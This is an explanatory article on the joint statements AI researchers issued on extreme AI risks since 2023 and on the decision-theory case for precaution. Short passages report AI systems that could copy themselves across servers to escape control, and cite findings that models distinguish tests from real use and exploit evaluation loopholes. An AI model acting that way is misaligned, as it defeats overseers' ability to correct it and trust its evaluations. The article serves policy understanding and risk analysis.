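# Scientists' joint statements on extreme AI risks, and what governments adopted from them

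## What are these statements, and who issued them?

Since 2023, groups of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have signed a series of joint texts about the worst harms AI could cause. The texts range from a single sentence to a research agenda of more than ninety pages. Most are based on the idea that governments should act against such harms before anyone has proved they will happen. The signers include several winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, along with professors from China, Europe and North America and senior staff of the companies that build the most powerful systems.

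*Frontier AI* means the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 policy paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, argues that scrutiny is most urgent for these models and that small, predictable ones should face few bureaucratic hurdles. An *extreme risk* is a possible harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or worse. The term refers to the size of the harm, not its probability.

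*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In the first, training goes subtly wrong and the system ends up pursuing a goal that nobody chose, because the reward signal rarely captures everything the developers want and the training data never cover every situation. If the system is also good at hacking and persuasion, it might copy itself across servers as computer worms do, and people might then be unable to intervene. In the second, which doesn't require any system to scheme, companies, armies and governments under competitive pressure hand more and more decisions to AI systems and drop the expensive human checks.

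A *dangerous-capability evaluation* is a test of whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into computer systems or help to make a pandemic pathogen. A test can show that a model has a capability but can't rule it out, because a model that fails may still succeed in a slightly different setting or after its developer has improved it. Bengio and colleagues emphasized this limitation, which is why they wanted large safety margins wherever a decision depends on a test finding no dangerous capability.

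### What a signature commits someone to

These texts are four different kinds of document, and a person's name means something different on each. People often cite them together as if they all supported the same proposal.

An *open letter* is short, and most signers can only accept or reject it as written. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, issued the first big one in March 2023. It called for an immediate pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and had over 1,100 early signatures, as ITPro reported in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *International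 AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) lists both statements among the events that had spread concern about catastrophic AI risk. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work; the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the signatures at over 50,000. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, and "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, are also open letters. The second had been signed by 1,134 employees of AI companies at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. These counts show how many people will accept a sentence or two, but they are poor evidence of what the signers would accept in detail, and the 50,000 signers are clearly not all experts.

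An *argued paper* commits its authors to reasons and evidence as well as a request. The *Science* paper has 25 authors. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a press release from the day of publication in May 2024, described it as the first time that so large and international a group had agreed on priorities for policymakers. The paper's abstract calls it a "short consensus paper" but also acknowledges a lack of consensus about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The 25 authors can agree with one another even though the wider field does not. Readers also cannot tell which of a dozen recommendations any one co-author would have signed alone.

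The most recent argued paper is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. All of them wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*), so Pachocki's authorship does not commit OpenAI to anything in the paper.

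A *negotiated dialogue statement* comes out of a meeting. The main series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together mainly Chinese and Western scientists. Diplomats call this kind of meeting track II, meaning that participants may know people in government but speak for themselves. In a guide for organisers of such meetings, Guest and colleagues expected the Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average, which may limit what they can say. They also argued that publishing a statement is worthwhile because if each side can see that the other is worried, neither can use the excuse that its own caution would go unreciprocated. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants at the 2026 London meeting drafted and signed their statement over three days.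 This process tends to produce general wording, but each sentence that remains has presumably survived objections from people with quite different governments, so a short list of signatures is more informative than its length suggests.

The Rome Declaration of July 2026 is also a text that participants adopted at the end of a three-day meeting. But Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that the more than 200 participants included religious leaders, peace campaigners and nuclear weapons specialists as well as AI experts. The declaration is therefore weaker evidence of what AI scientists in particular think.

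A *research agenda* requires the least political agreement from its contributors. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which carries a notice that it is "not a policy document". Its contributors agree only on which safety problems deserve research, so someone who opposes all AI regulation could contribute in good conscience. That probably helps to explain why the participants ranged from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Its predecessor, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drew on existing research frameworks and several rounds of participants' comments.

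The *International AI Safety Report* is separate from these statements, though readers easily confuse them. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series as a review of the evidence. Bengio chairs it, and over 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the United Kingdom, nominated members of its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and a disclaimer warns that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including the chair. It describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The report recommends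 neither course, whereas Bengio argued firmly for acting early in the *Science* paper. Citing the Safety Report as an endorsement of red lines or a slowdown is a mistake, because those proposals come from the joint statements.

### The same few people

Seven researchers account for much of the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto have both won the Turing Award, and Hinton has also won a Nobel Prize. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University was China's first Turing Award winner. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and his colleague Dawn Song works on AI security. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Xue Lan, who studies AI governance, are both at Tsinghua.

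All seven co-wrote the *Science* paper, and all but Hinton sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore report. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang founded IDAIS. Hinton joined later, and the biographies in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* list him as a signer in Beijing and Venice. Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to the Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The people who do the drafting also overlap. Mindermann is the last-named author of both the *Science* paper and the September 2026 paper. He also took part in Singapore and was for a time scientific adviser to Bengio on the Safety Report.

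The fourteen texts issued over three and a half years show that a small group of very senior people, in China as well as the West, has held the same concern for years and has kept finding others willing to sign. Counting the texts as fourteen independent judgements would overstate the growth in support.

The organisers overlap as well. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names the Safe AI Forum as the body behind IDAIS, and the forum's chief executive, Fynn Heide, is one of the three people who wrote the organisers' guide in 2023. Singapore's government convened the Singapore meetings. The 2026 secretariat included the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, along with staff from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, and from the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, yet it also helps to run the Singapore process, which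 avoids policy. Nothing suggests that this distorted the research agenda, but sceptics have good reason to want to know about it.

The Rome meeting, by contrast, grew out of efforts to prevent nuclear war. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and an existing laureates' assembly on nuclear war initiated it, and the Vatican hosted it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). Pugwash, which has brought scientists together over nuclear weapons since the 1950s, was an organising partner, according to its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

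### The texts in order

The table covers the main texts. For the earlier dialogues, it uses the one-line summaries in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. For Venice, it uses the entry *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. The wording of the Rome text is from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

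| Date | Text | Who signed or wrote it | What they asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Over 1,100 early signers, including Bengio and Elon Musk | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | ITPro |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Researchers and company heads, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Guest and colleagues, for the organiser |
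| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford | Yao and others | Global action on AI safety | IDAIS |
| March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing | Yao, Hinton and others | Red lines for AI development | IDAIS |
| 20 May 2024 | *Science* paper | 25 authors, including all seven above | Stronger regulation that tightens as capabilities grow; more safety research | Bengio and colleagues |
| September 2024 | IDAIS-Venice | Yao, Hinton and others | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance, research on verification | AGORA |
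| April 2025 (meeting) | First Singapore Consensus | Over 100 participants from 11 countries | Shared priorities for safety research | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |
| July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai | Hinton, Yao and others | International cooperation against misaligned AI | IDAIS |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Over 50,000 signers | A conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence | Center for AI Safety |
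| By June 2026 | IDAIS-London | Yao, Bengio, Zhang, Russell and others | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Tsinghua University |
| July 2026 | Second Singapore Consensus | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries | Updated research priorities | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |
| 16 July 2026 | Rome Declaration | Participants in the Nobel laureates' assembly | Coordinated slowdown of frontier AI; nuclear disarmament | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly |
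| 28 July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | 1,134 AI company employees at launch | Tools for pacing automated AI development | The Next Web |
| 28 September 2026 | Intelligence explosion paper | 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Song, Pachocki and Clark | Insight into automated AI research, ways to constrain it, preparation | Chan and colleagues |

### From preparing to slowing down

The earliest letter made the bluntest request, for a pause, and no major developer paused. For the next two years the signers mostly asked for preparation: institutions, tests, agreed limits and emergency plans. They treated slowing down as a fallback. The *Science* paper, for instance, calls on governments to be ready to halt development if worrying capabilities appear, but nobody proposed a halt in 2024.

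The superintelligence statement of October 2025 made restraint the main demand again. Its signers wanted a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, this prohibition would have no set end date, and anyone who wanted it lifted would have to show that both conditions had been met.

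At Rome the laureates and their guests called on governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development". They also addressed *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. They wrote that no organisation should start a fully automated version without the means to monitor it and, if needed, halt it. This is less than a ban, and the declaration sets no threshold for the slowdown and names no body to decide when it should begin. The slowdown takes up one sentence in a text with six headings, the longest of them on nuclear disarmament, so some participants may well have signed for other reasons. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value depends on what governments do next.

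"Pacing the Frontier" appeared twelve days later and drew more attention because of who had signed it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did Clark and Pachocki, and Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures soon afterwards. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers worried that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They thought society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

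They made a modest request, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary". Clarke calls the request vague, which seems fair. Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the language, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The reasoning is the prisoner's dilemma in that title, in which each company might accept a slower pace if all did, but would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

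Support for slowing down has spread from critics and academics to the people who run the laboratories, as Axios says, but company leaders were already alarmed about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, three years before they would sign anything about the pace of their own work.

Chan and colleagues supplied the argument that the July letter lacked. By an *intelligence explosion* they mean AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. As AI systems take over research tasks, they act as extra researchers. Those researchers produce better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Against this runs the usual experience that discoveries get harder to make. A quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort, captures the balance once AI does all the research:

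- if *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty wins and progress fades;
- if *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same rate;
- if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as that remains true.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

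Those conditions are highly uncertain, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Their estimates rest on limited data and stylised models. The available evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which may also limit how quickly models can improve. Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to an explosion is consistent with the evidence, but they do not forecast one. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported them as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, when they had written "could".

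Their proposals on pace are nonetheless the most specific in the series. Chan and colleagues say governments should consider limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period. GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, calls this a "speed limit" in its summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They say governments should also prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres and to verify that rivals are keeping to an agreement. They acknowledge that delay postpones medical and other benefits, and that a badly designed mechanism could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

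As the statements' requests about the pace of AI development have become more specific, their signatories have become less international. The *Science* paper had four authors at Chinese institutions. The September 2026 paper has none, and "Pacing the Frontier" is a request to the US government from people at AI companies. Yao and Zhang did sign a statement with Bengio and Russell in London in 2026, but it was about preventing AI-enabled attacks. Yet the July signers argued that no company or country can slow AI down alone.

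## Why act before the danger is proven?

The signers who ask for preparation and the signers who ask for a slower pace face the same difficulty. They want governments to bear costs now to prevent a harm that nobody has shown will happen. Bengio and colleagues made the fullest case for this in the 2024 *Science* paper. They didn't present it as a formal argument, but their reasoning comes down to five premises:

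1. AI systems that outperform people across many critical domains could arrive in this decade or the next.
2. Some of the harms these systems could cause would be irreversible.
3. Adequate safeguards take years to build.
4. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out.
5. Being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early.

They conclude that governments and companies should prepare for the largest risks long before those risks appear.

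### Which premises are factual?

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in 2024, argues for acting early because highly capable general-purpose AI might arrive soon, and does not forecast that it will. At the time, investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while each year chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates imply roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. The largest companies also had the cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. These trends don't prove that more computing power leads to general competence. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, it was still plausible that progress before 2030 could stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

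Irreversibility is partly a question of fact and partly a question of values. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that every loss is trivially irreversible, because time runs one way, and distinguished two more useful meanings. An irreversible harm may take away flexibility that people would have wanted later, or it may destroy something distinctive that nothing else can replace. Engineers can investigate whether people could regain control of an AI system that had copied itself across the world's servers, but how much worse human extinction is than a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity depends on values.

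"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," published in *Science*, gives little evidence that safeguards take years. It points to climate change, which societies took decades to acknowledge and confront, and to an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. It also argues that developers cannot solve the open problems in oversight and robustness just by training bigger models. That's plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how long the work would take, and it acknowledges uncertainty about whether technical research can solve these problems in time.

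The evidence on the limits of testing is better, and it has grown since 2024. The *Science* paper warned that year that advanced systems might behave differently under evaluation. In February 2026, the Safety Report found that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. It also reported that several companies had released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had proved that they would.

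The argument for acting early depends mostly on a claim about costs that Bengio and his co-authors assert in half a sentence: "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". This is partly an estimate of how large the costs are, for which they give no figures, and partly a judgement about how to weigh money against lives and people now alive against later generations. Someone who cares little about the distant future could accept all their facts and still think the two costs are much closer.

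The argument also assumes that the proposed measures would reduce the risk, a premise that isn't on the list. The paper says only that more research "may" reduce it.

### The argument as a calculation

An economist would write the argument as a comparison of expected values. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody prepares, *r* the share of that risk that preparation removes, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile if

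*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *p* is 1%, *r* is 10%, *L* is $100 trillion (roughly a year of world economic output) and *C* is $20 billion. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. The expected benefit of preparing is 0.01 × 0.10 × $100 trillion, or $100 billion, which leaves a net value of $80 billion after subtracting the cost. If *p* is only 0.01%, the expected benefit drops to $1 billion, which is less than the cost. Preparing breaks even when *p* equals *C* / (*r* × *L*), which here is 0.2%.

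Public argument about AI risk is mostly about *p*, how likely the danger is, but *r*, the share of the risk that preparation removes, matters just as much. If preparation removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the expected benefit would be $10 billion and the programme would not be worth its cost, even with *p* unchanged. A person who thinks safety research and regulation achieve very little can therefore take the danger seriously and still oppose the spending.

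Counting in dollars probably understates the case for preparing. Measured by expected dollar losses, a 1% chance of losing $100 trillion is as bad as a certain loss of $1 trillion. Most people would prefer the certain loss, because each further trillion hurts more than the one before. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, some scholars think this aversion to large losses gives ordinary decision theory all the caution anyone needs, provided the probabilities are known. Others reject such calculations because they think some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them.

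### What if we wait for better evidence?

A government can also fund research and decide later. Suppose two years of research would settle whether the danger is real, but that starting two years late would halve *r* to 5%. If the danger is real, late preparation avoids 5% of $100 trillion, which is $5 trillion, at a cost of $20 billion. That leaves $4.98 trillion. There is a 1% chance of being in this situation, and otherwise the government spends nothing, so waiting has an expected value of $49.8 billion. Acting now is worth $80 billion and is the better choice. (To keep things simple, the example leaves out the price of the research and treats money in two years as equal to money today.)

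Waiting gives up $50 billion of expected protection and saves $19.8 billion on average, because there is a 99% chance that the government will never have to spend the $20 billion. If *C* is $60 billion instead, the average saving rises to $59.4 billion, and waiting is better, netting $49.4 billion compared with $40 billion for acting now. Waiting is also better at the original cost if delay does little damage, leaving *r* above about 8% after two years. The case for acting now therefore depends on the claim that safeguards take years to build, which is the claim the *Science* paper supports with the least evidence.

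The example assumed that research would settle the question. Suppose instead that it would detect a real danger only half the time, and that the government would do nothing after a reassuring result. At a cost of $60 billion, the value of waiting falls from $49.4 billion to $24.7 billion, and acting now is again the better choice. Waiting is only useful if the government learns something reliable in the meantime, which weakens the argument sometimes made for holding off until better tests exist.

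Economists worked out the theory behind this in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered how a government should decide whether to develop land when it doesn't yet know how much the land would be worth if left wild. A government that preserves the land can still build if it learns that the wilderness has little value, but a government that builds can't get the wilderness back if it turns out to be valuable. Preservation therefore has an extra value, even for a government that isn't averse to risk, because it leaves the government free to use what it learns. The French economist Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. The OECD calls this extra value *quasi-option value* and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

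Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to this theory. Building a system that nobody can switch off resembles clearing the wilderness, which is a reason to hold back until people understand the system better. But money spent on safeguards can't be recovered either. As the OECD notes, the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, for example when a government invests in equipment that has only one use. In the example above, waiting had value only because the government couldn't recover the $20 billion. A government therefore can't decide what to do based on irreversibility alone, and has to compare the two losses.

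The value of learning also differs from the value of delay, though the two are easy to confuse. Traeger showed in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) that quasi-option value measures only what learning is worth to someone who has already chosen to preserve. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a second measure, for business investment, that gives the net value of preserving. In the example, learning first would save the government $19.8 billion on average, but waiting would still be a mistake because it would cost $50 billion in lost protection.

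Governments often have a cheaper choice than full preparation. Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Suppose $5 billion spent now on trained inspectors, incident reporting and basic research would keep *r* at 10% for two years. The government could then spend the main sum only if the danger proved real.

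| Policy (illustrative figures) | Net value if *C* is $20 billion | Net value if *C* is $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| Wait two years, then prepare only if the danger is real | $49.8 billion | $49.4 billion |
| Spend $5 billion now to keep the option open, then prepare only if the danger is real | $94.8 billion | $94.4 billion |

The option is the best of the three at either cost. At the lower cost, it would still beat full preparation at any price below $19.8 billion. The economist Alan Randall reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He would demand less evidence of danger before adopting a measure if the measure itself is likely to produce evidence. Reporting duties and outside testing are likely to produce much more evidence than a ban on training large models, which would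 leave researchers without those models to study. The table can't show whether $5 billion, or any other sum, would keep the option open. If the safeguards depend on scientific breakthroughs, a government may have excellent inspectors after two years but still have no safeguards for them to enforce.

### Weak and strong precaution

In environmental policy, this kind of reasoning is called the *precautionary principle*, the idea that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. The wording comes, with small changes, from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. That version is fairly weak. It applies only to "cost-effective" measures, and states are expected to act according to their capabilities. Its main effect is to rule out scientific uncertainty alone as an excuse for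 not acting. A government may still decline to act because a measure is too expensive or wouldn't work.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They held that people *should* take precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even before science has fully established cause and effect. They also said that whoever proposes the activity should bear the *burden of proof*, meaning the duty to show that it is safe. Unlike the Rio text, their version does not limit precaution to cost-effective measures, but it requires an open and democratic examination of the alternatives, including doing nothing.

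The word "precaution" appears neither in the body of the *Science* paper nor in the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. Critics have long called the precautionary principle unscientific and paralysing, so leaving it out may have been tactical. However, Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, told ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 that "we should apply the precautionary principle" to AI, because uncertainty is high, the stakes are large and progress may be exponential. He said this implied an urgent need for international agreement on limits that no AI system should cross, and suggested that crossing certain thresholds could trigger further research and human oversight "until proven safe". These proposals rely on the stronger Wingspread version of the principle, since the Rio version alone would equally support a modest programme of monitoring.

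Bengio and his co-authors combine the two versions. Their general argument is the Rio one, that uncertainty doesn't excuse delay. They go further for the most powerful systems, saying that nobody should treat them as "safe unless proven unsafe" and that developers should carry the burden of proof.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, asks developers to show that risk stays within acceptable limits, a standard that regulators already use elsewhere. Because this standard doesn't require certainty, it answers a common complaint about reversing the burden of proof, which is that nobody can prove a technology safe. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri observed that a company has a reason not to investigate its product if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. Requiring the company to make the case for safety gives it a reason to investigate.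 Arcuri discusses a compromise in which critics first provide some evidence of serious harm and the company must then supply information.

Regulators can also build caution into their measurements. When toxicologists know what dose of a chemical animals tolerate, they usually divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. The factor is deliberately cautious, not an exact estimate of how much more sensitive people are. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, similarly calls for large safety margins around capability tests, and says better tests would allow smaller ones. But nobody has comparable experience with AI to guide the choice of margin.

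### Deciding without a probability

The calculation with *p* works only if someone can supply a value for *p*. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when people know the probabilities and of *uncertainty* when they know only the possible outcomes. Extreme harm from AI falls under uncertainty, or perhaps under ignorance, since nobody can be confident of having listed all the outcomes.

One rule that requires no probabilities is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is absurd as a rule for every decision, because someone who followed it would turn down a 99% chance of a large gain to avoid a 1% chance of ending up slightly worse off. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the other options have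 unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

How well AI meets these conditions depends on the precaution. Society gives up little by adopting safety research and government monitoring, so the condition about gains is easily met. A long prohibition could mean giving up enormous gains. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," the *Science* paper, says that AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards, and people do care about those benefits. Gardiner's version of maximin therefore supports the 2024 requests much better than it supports the 2025 superintelligence statement.

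Under another rule, *minimax regret*, people choose the option they would regret least in the worst case. With the illustrative figures, preparing for a danger that turns out not to exist wastes $20 billion, while failing to prepare for a real one forgoes about $10 trillion in expected protection. Governments following this rule would therefore prepare. But the rule is clearly flawed, because it ignores how likely the danger is. Governments would prepare at any cost up to $5 trillion, even against a one-in-a-billion threat.

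Sunstein is a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, but he defended a narrow version of it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when the burdens of a measure come immediately and the benefits arrive long after they have left office. And risk differs from uncertainty, so a method that suits car insurance may not suit an unprecedented event. The point about politicians seems especially relevant to AI, because the burden of limiting a country's own AI companies is visible right away, while no one sees a disaster that the limits prevent.

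The philosopher Daniel Steel, who wrote a 2014 book on the precautionary principle, offers a useful test for when a precaution goes too far. In his account, each version of the principle has three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how much people must know about it, and what they should do in response. These parts must be *proportionate* to one another, which requires *consistency* and *efficiency*. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not rule out the same precautions it calls for. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

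A rule that forbids anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe contradicts itself. It would forbid frontier AI, but it would also forbid banning frontier AI, because a world without advanced AI could conceivably fail to stop a pandemic. A government therefore needs evidence that a catastrophe is more than conceivable before it acts. Steel advises setting the safety target first, then requiring only as much evidence as it takes to avoid such contradictions. If two measures would both meet the target, efficiency favours the less burdensome one. Duties that tighten only as capabilities grow, which the *Science* paper recommends, do well by this standard.

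Steel also argues from history. A well-known European study, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, collected cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof and many people were seriously harmed. These could simply be the memorable cases, so Steel also looked at the examples critics give of *excessive* precaution. He found that in many of them governments had imposed no regulation at all, and in most of the others the rules were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. He concluded that regulation is systematically biased towards delay when an influential party stands to gain soon and the harm is uncertain or far off.

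The AI industry fits that description almost perfectly, but the comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the critics. Doctors could count the victims of asbestos, but patients don't know what they missed when a cautious rule kept a medicine from being developed. Any historical tally will therefore tend to undercount the harm from excessive caution.

### Delay is dangerous too

Those invisible losses are the basis of the best-known objection to precaution. Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing", because in the relevant cases every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. If a new technology might kill people and its absence might also kill people, a rule against taking unproven risks forbids both courses. Applied to AI, the objection is that slowing development delays whatever diagnoses, drugs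 and scientific discoveries AI would have produced, and that some of the people who needed them will die in the meantime.

This is a decisive objection to any principle that considers only the dangers of acting. It is a much weaker objection to an argument that compares costs, because *C* can include the lost benefits. In the illustrative example, a programme that cost $20 billion to run and destroyed $90 billion of benefits would cost $110 billion in total. The expected protection was worth $100 billion, so the programme would fail the comparison. People who want to slow AI down should therefore give the public an estimate of what the delay would cost, and the joint statements so far contain hardly any attempt at one.

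Sunstein's objection is more serious for some measures than for others. Safety research and outside testing need not cause much delay, and their other benefits may offset some of their cost. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke recommend "dual purpose" precautions, which do some good even if the main danger never appears, as when a climate policy also cleans the local air. The *Science* paper similarly argues that present and future harms from AI often share mechanisms and solutions. Better methods for understanding why a model gave a certain answer would help a hospital this year, whether or not any AI system ever escapes human control. A coordinated slowdown, by contrast, is meant to cause delay, so the objection is most serious for the requests the signers have made since October 2025.

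Defenders of a slowdown usually answer that humanity can still enjoy a benefit that arrives late, but it cannot recover from extinction. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes roughly this argument about climate change, comparing a world that spent money unnecessarily with one in which survival has become very difficult. She thinks justice requires us to risk the unnecessary spending even if we can't say how likely the catastrophe is.

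The reply is a good one for humanity as a whole. But for a patient who dies before a treatment arrives, the loss caused by delay is also irreversible, so the two losses differ mainly in scale. Some philosophers would add that a government has a stronger duty not to harm its population than to benefit it, which would also favour caution. But that moral view is contested, and research into AI will not confirm it.

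Precaution can also increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma, so a company or country that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. In the formula, this could make *r* negative, and then even a free policy would be a bad one. This is a serious argument against slowing down alone, and a reason for the signers to want international agreements. A country can still prepare, since it loses little ground by training inspectors.

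### Would tiny probabilities justify anything?

The formula has another weakness. However small *p* is, someone can restore the case for action by making *L* larger. If *L* includes all the people who might live in future centuries, $100 trillion looks far too low. Making *L* a thousand times larger lowers the break-even probability from 0.2% to two in a million, and doing so again lowers it to two in a billion. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so anyone with a sufficiently terrible story could demand money. Philosophers call the extreme version *Pascal's mugging*, after the thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for the contents of your wallet.

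Some versions of the precautionary principle are fully open to this objection. The philosopher Martin Peterson once formulated a rule that requires people to discard any option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. Every option has such a chance, so the rule excludes them all.

Most defenders answer that a threat must be *plausible* before it counts at all. The philosopher David Resnik takes this to mean that there must be scientific arguments for it, such as a known mechanism, a precedent or a close analogy. A threat can pass that test and still be very improbable. The stranger in the thought experiment offers no mechanism, but extreme AI risk passes fairly easily, since the *Science* paper describes mechanisms for loss of control and computer worms are a precedent for software that spreads by copying itself.

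Plausibility is too vague a standard to fully solve the problem, however. A person who accepts that a threat is plausible and then ignores its probability is again using minimax regret, and would spend trillions on remote dangers. A second reply, based on Steel's consistency requirement, is stronger. If governments must take a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe from AI seriously, they must also take seriously a one-in-a-billion chance that *regulating* AI leads to catastrophe, perhaps by giving one government unchecked control of the technology. Nobody can say which of two such small chances is larger, so the argument gives guidance only when the evidence makes one danger clearly more likely than the other.

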